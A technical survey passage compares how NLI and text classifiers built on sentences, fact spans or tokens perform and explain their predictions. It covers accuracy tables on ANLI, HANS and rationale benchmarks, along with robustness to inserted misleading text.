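The sentence version, JEDI-sent, receives the sentence boundaries instead of learning to find spans. It keeps the global step and the final rule, and learns from the highlights which sentences are salient. SYRP-FT, the token classifier, has no global step. It applies the usual rules for a divided premise directly to its token labels, so a single contradicting token makes the final label "contradiction".

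The table gives accuracy in percent with DeBERTa-large after training on ANLI. Each HANS figure comes from the single model that scored best on ANLI's development data, and the other figures are averages over ten runs.

| System | Unit | ANLI | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DeBERTa-large | None | 68.1 | 56.0 | 90.4 | 68.9 | 79.1 |
| SenLR | Sentence | 67.5 | 56.3 | 86.3 | 64.5 | Not reported |
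| JEDI-sent | Sentence | 67.9 | 57.6 | 90.6 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| SLR-NLI | Span of the hypothesis | 64.1 | 54.7 | 87.5 | 65.8 | Not reported |
| JEDI | Fact span | 65.6 | 54.3 | 87.7 | 73.7 | 76.9 |
| FGLR | Generated fact | 67.7 | 52.7 | 82.0 | 77.0 | Not reported |
| SYRP-FT | Token | 65.8 | 46.3 | 88.8 | 65.3 | 33.0 |

On ANLI, both sentence systems and FGLR are within 0.6 points of the ordinary classifier. Tokens are 2.3 points behind it and fact spans are 2.5 points behind, a difference too small to favor either unit.

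FGLR beats JEDI by 2.1 points, but it also receives a hypothesis-conditioned fact, so this lead doesn't show that generated facts are better than extracted ones. Without that fact, FGLR's lead with DeBERTa-base is only 1.4 points.

On ConTRoL and RTE the order reverses, with JEDI ahead by 1.6 and 5.7 points respectively. One likely reason is that JEDI's encoder reads the complete premise, so a detail missing from every span can still affect the prediction, whereas FGLR's encoder receives only the list of facts.

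JEDI's 73.7% on WNLI is harder to interpret. It is less than five points above the ordinary classifier's score, a difference of about three of the 71 examples. JEDI can change a global prediction of entailment to neutral but never the reverse. Non-entailment is the more common class on WNLI, so a general tendency to answer neutral may have helped. With DeBERTa-base, JEDI scored 58.5%, slightly below the ordinary classifier.

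### Sentences against fact spans in the same design

JEDI and JEDI-sent give the cleanest comparison of two units because they share the encoder, the global step, the loss and the final rule. Each cell below gives JEDI-sent's accuracy, then JEDI's.

| Test data | DeBERTa-base | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 59.4 / 57.0 | 67.9 / 65.6 |
| ConTRoL | 52.6 / 49.3 | 57.6 / 54.3 |
| RTE | 85.0 / 83.3 | 90.6 / 87.7 |
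| WNLI | 62.4 / 58.5 | 67.8 / 73.7 |
| HANS | 80.6 / 75.0 | 83.1 / 76.9 |

Sentences did better in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was WNLI with DeBERTa-large, where the difference was about four examples. Moving from sentences to fact spans lowered accuracy on ANLI, ConTRoL and RTE by about two to three points.

Part of that loss may come from finding the spans rather than from using them. JEDI-sent starts with correct boundaries, while JEDI has to predict its own and can miss the span that matters. Giving JEDI the correct fact spans at test time would separate the two causes, but the paper reports no such test.

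McCoy and colleagues generated every HANS premise as a single sentence, so JEDI-sent can judge only the whole premise. Its 83.1% on HANS therefore doesn't measure the effect of dividing a text into sentences. In effect, JEDI-sent classifies the premise twice and answers entailment only if both results are entailment. Models that rely on shared words answer entailment too often on HANS, so the second check could well explain why JEDI-sent beats the ordinary classifier by 4 points. Chance could also contribute, since each figure comes from one model.

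### Do token units harm robustness?

Popovič and Färber conclude that classifying tokens "substantially harms robustness" while giving a finer explanation. They rest this mainly on HANS, and cite ConTRoL and WNLI as further support. The table shows how far SYRP-FT was ahead of JEDI (+) or behind it (−), in points:

| Test data | DeBERTa-base | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| ConTRoL | +0.2 | −8.0 |
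| RTE | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| WNLI | −2.8 | −8.4 |
| HANS | −43.4 | −43.9 |

The RTE results don't support the conclusion. With DeBERTa-large, the token classifier scored higher on RTE than JEDI, SenLR, SLR-NLI and FGLR. The WNLI gap of 8.4 points amounts to about six examples.

On ConTRoL, the large gap appears with only one encoder. It arises partly because the token classifier fell from 49.5% to 46.3% with the stronger encoder, while every other system in the comparison improved by at least 2 points. Popovič and Färber do not explain the drop. Their earlier draft also gave different ConTRoL scores for JEDI and JEDI-sent, although the scores on the other datasets were the same. With DeBERTa-base, JEDI rose from 46.3% in the draft to 49.3% in the published paper, and JEDI-sent rose from 46.1% to 52.6%, but the token classifier's scores did not change. If the researchers corrected the evaluation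 of one design but not the other, the two are no longer comparable. They may instead have rerun everything and found no change for tokens, but a result that moves by up to 6.5 points between versions is weak support for a general claim.

That leaves HANS, where the gap is enormous and nearly the same size with both encoders. Besides reliance on shared words, the dataset tests two narrower shortcuts that also lead a model to answer entailment:

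- The subsequence shortcut accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise. It would infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- The constituent shortcut accepts any complete grammatical part. It would infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Both are especially hazardous for extracted units. If a system cut "the artist slept" out of the sentence and judged it alone, it would have to answer entailment, since the span and the hypothesis are identical. JEDI can avoid this error only because its encoder has also read the word "If". Its score of 76.9%, about the level of the crowd workers whom McCoy and colleagues tested (76%), depends on context from outside the span. That context helps accuracy but makes the span a less complete explanation.

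Shortcuts alone can't account for 33%, since answering entailment every time would score 50%. Let E be the share of entailed pairs that the token classifier labels entailment, and F the share of non-entailed pairs that it wrongly labels entailment. The classes are equally large, so

Accuracy = (E + 1 − F) / 2

At 33% accuracy, F is 34 points higher than E, so the classifier must have answered entailment much more often for non-entailed pairs than for entailed ones. For example, it could have accepted every non-entailed pair and rejected a third of the entailed ones. Reversing its answers would give 67% accuracy.

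Three explanations seem possible. The first is that the weakness is real, and that the model both relies on shortcuts and mislabels entailed pairs as contradictions, since one wrong token is enough to reject a pair.

Another is how the evaluation converted ANLI's three labels to HANS's two, which the JEDI paper doesn't describe. If it accepted only neutral as non-entailment, every non-entailed pair that a system labelled a contradiction would have counted as an error, and a classifier that often predicts contradiction could score far below 50%. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened. A breakdown by class would help to rule it out, but the appendix has none.

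The third is luck. HANS has 30,000 pairs, but they come from only 30 templates, and BERT's accuracy in the original experiments varied sharply by sentence type. If a model got each template either entirely right or entirely wrong, 33% would mean ten templates right, and tossing a coin for each template would give ten or fewer about 5% of the time. Luck deserves some weight because each figure comes from only one selected model, but the similar score with DeBERTa-base (31.6%) makes it less likely.

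JEDI scored 73.3% on HANS without the global step and 74.5% with a standard loss, so neither the missing global step nor the loss explains the gap. But the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers retrained JEDI without the global step or only switched it off for the test. If they only switched it off, the encoder had still learned from whole-example labels, which SYRP-FT never did. An ordinary classifier trained only on such labels scored 79.1%, so training on them might be what keeps a model accurate on HANS.

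One token classifier, trained only on highlights, fails badly on HANS, but this doesn't show that using tokens caused the failure. A token classifier that also learned from whole-example labels would be a much better test.

Fact spans preserved most of the ordinary classifier's robustness but did not add to it, except perhaps on WNLI. JEDI scored 2.2 points below the ordinary classifier on HANS, and it also scored lower on ConTRoL and RTE. These results give little support to the researchers' original idea that dividing a text into facts makes a model more robust.

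### What else differs between the systems

The seven rows of the main comparison look like a test of units, but the systems differ in several other ways:

| System | Text the encoder reads for each judgment | Training signal | Global step | Use of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLR-NLI | Whole premise, part of the hypothesis | Whole-example labels | No | None |
| SenLR | One sentence and the hypothesis | Whole-example labels | No | None |
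| JEDI-sent | Whole premise and hypothesis | Labels and highlights | Yes | For training data |
| JEDI | Whole premise and hypothesis | Labels, highlights and fact spans | Yes | For training data |
| FGLR | One fact and the hypothesis | Whole-example labels | No | For training data and every new text |
| SYRP-FT | Whole premise and hypothesis | Highlights | No | For training data |

The losses also differ. SLR-NLI, SenLR and FGLR train the highest unit score towards 0 or 1, while JEDI and SYRP-FT have a target for each span or token.

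When training SLR-NLI with DeBERTa-large, Stacey and colleagues (2023) left out every example whose hypothesis had more than ten spans because of the model's memory requirements. This removed 11.46% of the training data, so SLR-NLI's score of 64.1% may understate how well a model using hypothesis spans can perform with the larger encoder.

SenLR and JEDI-sent both use sentences, so comparing them gives some idea of how much these other choices matter. Their accuracy on ANLI is almost the same (67.5% and 67.9%). On RTE, JEDI-sent is 4.3 points ahead with DeBERTa-large and 1.3 points ahead with DeBERTa-base. JEDI-sent can use the rest of the premise to resolve a word like "It", and SenLR cannot, which would explain at least part of the gap. The highlights and the global step may also contribute. Two systems with the same unit can therefore differ more on unfamiliar data than JEDI and JEDI-sent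 do, which share a design but use different units.

SYRP-FT judges every token of the premise and has no global step, yet its accuracy on ANLI was 6.1 points higher than JEDI's without its global step. If SYRP-FT's errors were independent, they would have accumulated over so many tokens and ruined its accuracy, so they must cluster strongly.

### The trend across encoders

With stronger encoders, the unit-based systems did less well relative to the ordinary classifier. The table shows each system's accuracy on ANLI minus that of the ordinary classifier with the same encoder, in points. SenAI applies the ordinary classifier to single sentences and FactAI applies it to single facts, both without further training.

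| System | Unit | BERT-base | DeBERTa-base | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLR-NLI | Span of the hypothesis | −2.7 | −5.5 | −4.0 |
| SenAI | Sentence | +1.1 | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| SenLR | Sentence | +1.1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| JEDI-sent | Sentence | Not tested | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| FactAI | Generated fact | −0.1 | −3.6 | −5.9 |
| FGLR | Generated fact | +2.0 | +2.2 | −0.4 |
| JEDI | Fact span | Not tested | −1.5 | −2.5 |
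| SYRP-FT | Token | Not tested | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| *Accuracy of the ordinary classifier* | None | 48.1% | 58.5% | 68.1% |

Three of the five systems beat the ordinary classifier with BERT-base, but none did with DeBERTa-large. When DeBERTa-large replaced DeBERTa-base, every system that divides the premise lost between 1.0 and 2.6 points relative to the ordinary classifier. Only SLR-NLI, which divides the hypothesis, narrowed its gap to the ordinary classifier, despite the missing training examples.

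The decline is steepest for systems that weren't trained with their units. When DeBERTa-large replaced BERT-base, the ordinary classifier gained 20 points on whole premises but only 14.2 when FactAI applied it to single facts. FGLR, which trains on the facts, gained 17.6. Much of what a better encoder learns from whole premises evidently doesn't carry over to single facts, so training with the units becomes more important as the encoder improves.

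FGLR shows a similar pattern on RTE. It was 0.4 points ahead of the ordinary classifier with BERT-base, 4.2 behind with DeBERTa-base and 8.4 behind with DeBERTa-large. The better encoders were still given the same generated facts, and a detail missing from those facts widens the gap more when the encoder could have used it in the full text. SenLR also went from 0.3 points ahead to 4.1 behind on RTE. On ConTRoL, neither system shows a clear trend.

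The four models that Huang tested on divided SNLI hypotheses showed no such trend either, but their accuracy on whole hypotheses differed by only one point, so a trend would have been hard to see.

The pattern on ANLI rests on three encoders, and BERT differs from DeBERTa in design and pretraining as well as in strength. Still, it suggests that dividing the premise may improve accuracy, as in FGLR's 2.2-point gain with DeBERTa-base, only when the encoder has room to improve.

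## Classifying from selected sentences or selected tokens

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor reads all the selected units together, so the explanation is less specific than a unit-by-unit classifier's. If the predictor reads three sentences, the label may depend on one of them or on all three. Most of the evidence on these models comes from fact verification, reading comprehension and reviews.

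### The mask and its length limit

If accuracy were the only aim, the selector would usually do best to keep the whole text. Training therefore adds a penalty on its mask z (1 for each kept unit, 0 for the rest) to the prediction error:

Loss = −log p(y | z ⊙ x) + Ω(z)

Here p(y | z ⊙ x) is the probability that the predictor gives the correct label y after reading only the kept part of the text x. The penalty Ω takes several forms. For a text of L tokens, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, write it as

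Ω(z) = λ₁ max(0, |z|/L − d) + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁| / (L − 1)

where |z| is the number of kept tokens and d is the share that the designer allows. The first term is zero until the selection exceeds d. The second counts switches between keeping and dropping. In a text of 100 tokens, one block of 20 in the middle has two switches, while 20 isolated tokens can have 40. The λ terms set how much each part matters.

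Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, select sentences and control the length with an expected share π. If the selector keeps a sentence with probability θ, the penalty for that sentence is proportional to

θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

This penalty is zero when θ equals π. With π = 0.2, it is 1.15 at θ = 0.9 and 0.18 at θ = 0.01, so the penalty for confidently keeping a sentence is about six times the penalty for ruling one out. The selector will therefore assign a high θ only to sentences that improve the prediction. At test time the model keeps the highest-scoring sentences, up to the share π.

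Recent work still sets targets for how much text to keep. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) penalises the squared difference between the number of units kept and a target, which discourages selections that are too short as well as too long. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) and *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) both select tokens, and combine a target for the share kept with a preference for unbroken stretches.

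### Training a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. A small change usually leaves a mask of zeros and ones exactly as it was, so there is no gradient to follow. Researchers have found several ways around this:

- **Sampling masks.** In the original design, which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola published in 2016, the selector draws random masks, and training makes the masks that led to good predictions more likely. There are so many possible masks that results vary widely between runs.
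- **Sampling soft masks.** Paranjape and colleagues found that method unstable. They add random noise to each sentence's score and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. The numbers end up close to 0 or 1 but still change smoothly with the scores.
- **Sparse optimisation.** Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, use no random draws. Their system computes the mask that maximises Σ sᵢzᵢ + Σ rᵢzᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ², with a fixed limit on Σ zᵢ. The selector supplies the token scores sᵢ, and the terms rᵢ reward keeping neighbours together. The last term lets the mask change smoothly with the scores. Many values come out as exactly zero, though others can be fractions.
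- **Separate training.** Jain and colleagues avoid the problem with a system called FRESH, which never trains the selector and predictor together.

FRESH first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and uses its attention weights or gradients to score the importance of each token. It then keeps either the k highest-scoring tokens or the k consecutive tokens with the highest total score. A second classifier is trained on these snippets alone and predicts the final label. The importance scores don't need to faithfully explain the first classifier, because the second one receives only the snippet.

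Separate training and sparse optimisation both make results much more stable. On sentences from film reviews, the 2016 design scored from 49 to 83 across five runs when it had to keep one block, while FRESH, using attention scores, stayed between 80 and 82. On hotel reviews, Guerreiro and Martins report 34 to 64 for one sampling method and 90 to 92 for SPECTRA.

Joint training has another weakness, which Brinner and Zarrieß (2024), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, call a dominant selector. The selector predicts the label from the whole text and encodes it in the kind of token it keeps, such as a comma for a positive review and a full stop for a negative one. The predictor then reads only the rationale, but the rationale isn't the reason for the label. Smaller units leave more room for such codes, since there are about 29 billion ways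 to keep 8 of 80 tokens and only three ways to keep one of three sentences. Using sentences doesn't rule the problem out, though, because even three choices are enough to encode a two-way label.

### What selection costs on familiar data

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five datasets. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, and AGNews contains short news items to sort by topic. In Evidence Inference, the task is to identify what a medical trial found. Movies contains full film reviews, and the task in MultiRC is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. The scores are macro-F1, and the FRESH columns show the better result from the two ways of scoring tokens.

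| Dataset | Words per text | Words kept | Full text | FRESH, one block | FRESH, scattered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 3 | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| AGNews | 30 | 6 | 94 | 88 | 91 |
| Evidence Inference | 349 | 35 | 73 | 68 | 66 |
| MultiRC | 297 | 59 | 68 | 67 | 66 |
| Movies | 728 | 218 | 95 | 94 | 94 |

The loss is 1 point where the predictor receives at least 59 words, and 9 points where it receives three. The same percentage limit can leave plenty of text from a long review but almost none from a single sentence.

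Jain and colleagues judge scattered tokens slightly better than blocks, but their results hardly support a preference. Across both scoring methods, blocks did better in five of ten comparisons and scattered tokens in three, with two ties. For the sampling methods that Guerreiro and Martins tested, scattered tokens did better in all twelve comparisons on classification tasks, once by 19 points. A likely reason for the difference is that FRESH trains its predictor on the same kind of snippet it receives at test time, whereas the sampling methods were restricted to blocks only at test time.

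Blocks are also easier to read. People who saw only FRESH's selections from MultiRC rated the readability of blocks at 3.7 out of 5 and of scattered tokens at 2.5. On Movies, people labelled 92% of reviews correctly from FRESH's block and 84% from a random block, so their ability to classify from a rationale is weak evidence that the selector chose well.

Paranjape and colleagues measured how much performance a classifier loses when it predicts from selected sentences. They also trained and tested a predictor on the sentences that people had marked as evidence, which separates the effect of reading less from the effect of choosing the wrong sentences. Among their datasets, FEVER consists of claims to check against Wikipedia, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions. The scores are F1, weighted by class size.

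| Dataset | Full text | Sentences the model selected | Sentences people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| Movies | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 |

When given the sentences that annotators marked, the predictor beat the full-text model on every dataset, so the loss comes from selecting the wrong sentences. The scores in the last column may be somewhat inflated, since annotators who know the answer can reveal it through what they mark. When the selector learned from human marks on a quarter of the training examples, scores came within a point of the full-text model's on FEVER and MultiRC, but rose only to 85.4 on Movies.

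In a rough comparison, the way of training seems to matter more than the unit. Selecting sentences with joint training lowered scores by 5 points on MultiRC and 7 on Movies. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the 2016 design, which selects tokens with joint training, lowered them by 4 and 8 points, while FRESH, which also selects tokens, lowered them by 1 point on each. The two studies used different encoders and kept different amounts of text.

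Selecting tokens can lower performance much more on a harder task. Brinner and Zarrieß tested four models with token selectors on classifying scientific abstracts by the hypotheses they address. An ordinary classifier had an F1 score of 77.6, and the four models ranged from 61.8 to 75.3. On film reviews, the gap was at most 3.5 points. Brinner and Zarrieß's own model scored 77.7 on the abstracts. It avoids the loss by classifying from the full text and predicting token scores alongside the label, so the label is not guaranteed to depend on the rationale alone.

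### The same selection with opposite answers

Guerreiro and Martins also adapted SPECTRA to NLI, where it selects pairs of matching words, one from each sentence. In one version, the predictor receives information about the premise only through these pairs. Limiting this version to four pairs lowered its score on SNLI from 85 to 82, and limiting it to six lowered its score on MNLI from 73 to 68.

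They then tested a model with word pairs on HANS, a set of template sentences that exposes reliance on shared words. After training on MNLI, the model labelled over 99% of entailed pairs correctly but at most about 1% of the others, as a model that relies on shared words would. Its overall accuracy was 50%, compared with 33% for Popovič and Färber's token classifier. Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data raised accuracy to almost 100% on both classes.

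Yet the two models selected similar word pairs, but the predictor used them differently. A reader who saw only the selected words couldn't have told which model had failed.

### Choosing one sentence without marked evidence

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, use one network both to choose a sentence and to classify it. BERT reads each sentence separately, together with the claim or question, and predicts a label. The highest score it gives any label serves as its confidence cᵢ in that sentence. Training weights the prediction error lᵢ of each sentence by that confidence:

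wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

Loss = Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ

The temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to the sentence with the highest confidence. Suppose τ is 1 and a document has two sentences, with errors of 0.1 and 2.0. If their confidences are 4 and 1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05 and the loss is 0.19. With the confidences swapped, the loss is 1.91. The network can therefore reduce its loss by assigning high confidence only to sentences that lead to the right label, without anyone having to mark those sentences. At test time, only the sentence with the highest confidence determines the label.

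| Dataset | BERT on the full text | One sentence, no marks | One sentence, trained with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| MultiRC | 67.7% | 66.8% | 69.1% |
| Movies | 90.1% | 60.6% | 85.8% |

On FEVER, selecting one sentence did not reduce performance, because one sentence is nearly always enough to settle the claim. The MultiRC result is more surprising, because every question there is supposed to need at least two sentences. Glockner and colleagues found that full-text BERT struggled with the same questions as the one-sentence models. Its macro-F1 was 93 on questions that all three one-sentence models answered correctly and 12 on those that none did. The full-text model was probably doing little reasoning across sentences, which would explain why selecting one sentence reduced performance so little.

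One-sentence explanations fail on Movies for a different reason. They suit documents whose evidence all points the same way, but a reviewer may praise the actors for four sentences and then write that the film "ultimately fails". The review is negative although those four sentences are clearly positive, so training either teaches the network to call praise negative or makes it less confident about praise. Either way, it gets worse at recognising positive reviews. The network found 93% of the negative reviews but only 32% of the positive ones. Human marks largely fix this by showing which sentences express the overall verdict.

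The predictor also reads the full claim, even when it sees only selected evidence. On a version of FEVER built so that giveaway words in the claims no longer help, macro-F1 was 64.5 for full-text BERT, 65.1 for the one-sentence model and 67.8 with marks. All three had scored about 90 on the ordinary test set.

### Adding a misleading sentence

A selector should be able to drop irrelevant text before it reaches the predictor. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to each input at test time without changing the correct label. Random words or a random Wikipedia sentence lowered the scores of both selector and full-text models by only 1 to 2 points. Sentences written to mislead lowered them far more. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the evidence, and to positive beer reviews they added "The tea looks horrible."

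The table gives scores before and after the misleading sentence is added. The second score is an average over placing the sentence at the beginning and at the end. All scores are accuracy except those for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset scored by F1. Paranjape and colleagues designed the bottleneck selector. The beer and hotel datasets have no human marks for training.

| Dataset | Unit | Share kept | Full text | Bottleneck selector | SPECTRA | Bottleneck selector trained with marks |
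|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Sentence | 40% | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | Sentence | 20% | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | Sentence | 70% | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer | Token | 10% | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 | – |
| Hotel | Token | 15% | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 | – |

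Chen and colleagues summarise the losses as often below 10 points for selective models and 11 to 27 points for full-text models. Their detailed results show a wider range for full-text models, from 7.7 points on MultiRC to 34.3 on Beer. The selective models trained without marks lost less than the full-text model on every dataset except Hotel. The selective model trained with marks lost slightly more than the full-text model on SQuAD.

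But a smaller loss doesn't always mean a better score under attack. On MultiRC, all the models in the table scored between 63.0% and 63.7% after the attack, and the selective ones lost less mainly because they started lower. On SQuAD, the full-text model still scored highest after the attack. Selection gave a clear advantage only on Beer and, for the bottleneck selector, on FEVER.

The same reasoning applies to training with human marks. The bottleneck selector lost 3 to 9 more points under attack when trained with them, which Chen and colleagues interpret as evidence that marks don't make a model more robust. But the marked version also started 2 to 9 points higher, and its scores after the attack were within about a point of the unmarked version's. On this evidence, marks improve accuracy on clean text, but the gain disappears under attack.

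### How often the selector keeps the added text

Chen and colleagues also measured the capture rate, the share of the added text that ends up in the rationale. On FEVER, with the misleading sentence at the beginning, the bottleneck selector kept it in 56% of cases, and in 88% after training with marks. Keeping 40% of sentences at random would capture it about 40% of the time. On MultiRC the rates were 36% and 59%, compared with about 20% for random selection. These selectors kept the misleading sentence more often than random selection would, presumably because it resembles the claim, and they protected the predictor only when they dropped it.

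Dropping the added sentence helps. On FEVER, the bottleneck model was 91.1% accurate when it kept the marked evidence and dropped the added sentence, 83.3% when it kept both, and 73.6% when it kept only the added sentence.

For tokens, the capture rate can be misleading. On Hotel it was only 18.4% for the bottleneck selector, but the added sentences were similar to "My car is very filthy", where selecting only the adjective gives 20%. When the adjective was "dirty" or "clean", the selector kept it 98.5% of the time. The task was to judge cleanliness, so the selector had learned to select these words, and it did so token by token, without accounting for the fact that they described a car. The predictor had little other text to outweigh them, which may be why selective models lost more than the full-text model. On Beer, where the task was to judge appearance, the selector kept "horrible" or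 "fabulous" only 20.5% of the time.

The position of the misleading sentence also matters. On SQuAD, the bottleneck model's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came at the beginning, but only to 72.1 when it came at the end.

Chen and colleagues removed most of the damage on FEVER by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and training the selector to drop them. The capture rate fell from 56% to 9%, and accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, almost the level on clean text. The full-text model that also learned from marks gained only 1.6 points from the same training, because it cannot remove a sentence that it identifies as irrelevant.

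These results don't show whether sentences or tokens are more robust, because the unit changes with the dataset. Selection had both its best and its worst result on the two token datasets. A fair test would train the same selector on sentences and on tokens from the same reviews, keeping the same share of the text.

### Changing the rationale but not the label

In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) looked for the opposite failure, in which the rationale changes but the prediction does not. They inserted short strings of unrelated words chosen to produce this failure. The table compares how these strings and hand-written sentences like those of Chen and colleagues affect SPECTRA on beer reviews. The last two columns cover only the reviews whose predicted label stayed the same.

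| Added text | Accuracy | Originally selected tokens still selected | Added tokens selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings chosen to change the rationale | 91.7% → 91.1% | 58% | 51% |
| Hand-written misleading sentences | 91.1% → 76.9% | 83% | 15% |

With the chosen strings, accuracy hardly changed, but the model dropped about two-fifths of its original rationale and selected half of the nonsense. The hand-written sentences mostly changed labels instead. Their effect on rationales may be larger than the table shows, because the rationale figures exclude reviews whose label changed, and those are probably the reviews in which the selector kept the misleading words.

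The problem was widespread across five selective models and five datasets. In some cases the selectors switched to punctuation and other meaningless tokens. Neither a stronger encoder nor training with human-marked rationales prevented the shifts, and training models to resist label changes didn't make their rationales noticeably more stable. A correct label therefore doesn't show that the rationale is intact. Here too the unit depends on the dataset, with sentences for FEVER and MultiRC and tokens for the three review datasets.

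### Scoring tokens within each sentence

Long documents create a separate difficulty for small units. In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) wanted to find token rationales in long documents without training on marked tokens. They started with Longformer, an encoder that reads a whole long document at once. When they used its attention weights to score tokens in film reviews, the scores matched the words people had marked about as well as random scores did.

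An existing method for learning token scores from document labels did little better. It trains only the highest and lowest scores in each document, so on average 5% of tokens received a training signal, and most scores stayed close to 1. Bujel and colleagues instead train every token's score, moving the top k% towards the document's label, 0 or 1, and the rest towards 0.

They then replaced Longformer with RoBERTa, a standard encoder, and ran it on one sentence at a time. The model gives each token a score ãᵢ between 0 and 1 and combines the token vectors tᵢ from all the sentences into one document vector:

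c = Σᵢ aᵢtᵢ, where aᵢ = ãᵢ^β / Σⱼ ãⱼ^β

The exponent β controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. A final layer predicts the label from c. The label depends on the whole document, although each token's vector depends only on its own sentence. The table compares the two encoders when their token scores are trained the same way. FCE and BEA are collections of essays by learners of English, labelled by proficiency, with grammatical errors marked as the rationale.

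| Data | Document F1, whole document → by sentence | Token F1, whole document → by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 92.6 → 91.9 | 14.1 → 25.5 |
| Negative film reviews | 93.9 → 90.8 | 19.6 → 27.3 |
| FCE essays | 89.1 → 81.3 | 22.2 → 21.1 |
| BEA essays | 93.5 → 89.1 | 19.1 → 20.4 |

On reviews, encoding each sentence separately produced much better token rationales but lowered classification performance by 1 to 3 points, or by 3 to 4 points compared with the best Longformer version. On essays, performance fell by 4 to 8 points and the rationales hardly changed. Judging a writer's proficiency may depend more on how sentences fit together, which RoBERTa can't capture when it encodes them one by one. The different encoders could also account for part of the gap.

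Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with phrases on SNLI, where information about the full sentence raised accuracy but lowered agreement with human judgments. Limiting the context seems to make a token's score better reflect what that token contributes.

This model is not select-then-predict, though, because tokens with low scores still add a little to the document vector. The label can therefore depend on words outside the rationale, so Bujel and colleagues claim only that their rationales are plausible, not faithful.

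## Highlighted words and sentences as an extra training signal

A classifier with rationale supervision can read the whole text, so unlike a selector, it can't lose accuracy by discarding evidence. People's highlights affect it only through the training loss, and nothing forces it to use the highlighted units.

### Two ways to add marks to the loss

One method gives the network a second task. Besides the label y, it predicts for each unit i the probability qᵢ that a person marked it. If mᵢ is 1 for marked units and 0 for the others, and the text has n units, the loss is

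Loss = −log p(y) − (λ/n) Σᵢ [mᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

where λ sets how much the marks count relative to the label. Both tasks share an encoder, so learning to find marked words can change how the encoder represents the text.

The other method adjusts scores that the network already produces. These can be attention weights, which add up to 1 and set how much each token contributes to the vector behind the label. They can also be attribution scores, which estimate each token's influence on the label, for instance from gradients. Training pulls each score rᵢ towards a target tᵢ taken from the marks:

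Loss = −log p(y) + (λ/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − tᵢ)²

With attention weights, this is called attention regularisation. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, illustrate it with the review "I hate this movie", in which a person has marked "hate". The scores below are invented:

| | I | hate | this | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted probability of a mark | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
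| Error in predicting the mark | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Squared distance from the mark | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the label error is 0.22. With λ = 1, predicting the marks adds 0.27 to the loss, and attention regularisation adds 0.18. Both terms raise the score for "hate" and lower the score for "movie".

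When a text has several marked tokens, their attention weights can't all be 1, so researchers usually rescale the marks. Some divide by the number of marked tokens. Others, including Herrewijnen and colleagues, use softmax, which gives each marked token e ≈ 2.7 times the target of an unmarked one. The target for "hate" is then 0.48. Softmax makes the signal weak on long texts. The film reviews in their study average 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked, so the target gives the marked tokens 16% of the attention, compared with 7% under uniform attention.

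### Marked sentences

Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, were the first to train a neural text classifier on marked passages. Their network turns each sentence j into a vector xⱼ. It then estimates the probability that a person would mark the sentence as evidence for the positive label (pⱼ⁺) or for the negative one (pⱼ⁻). The document's vector is a weighted sum,

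d = Σⱼ xⱼ · max(pⱼ⁺, pⱼ⁻)

and a final layer predicts the label from d. A sentence with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05 contributes 85% of its vector, while a line of plot summary with 0.04 and 0.06 contributes 6%.

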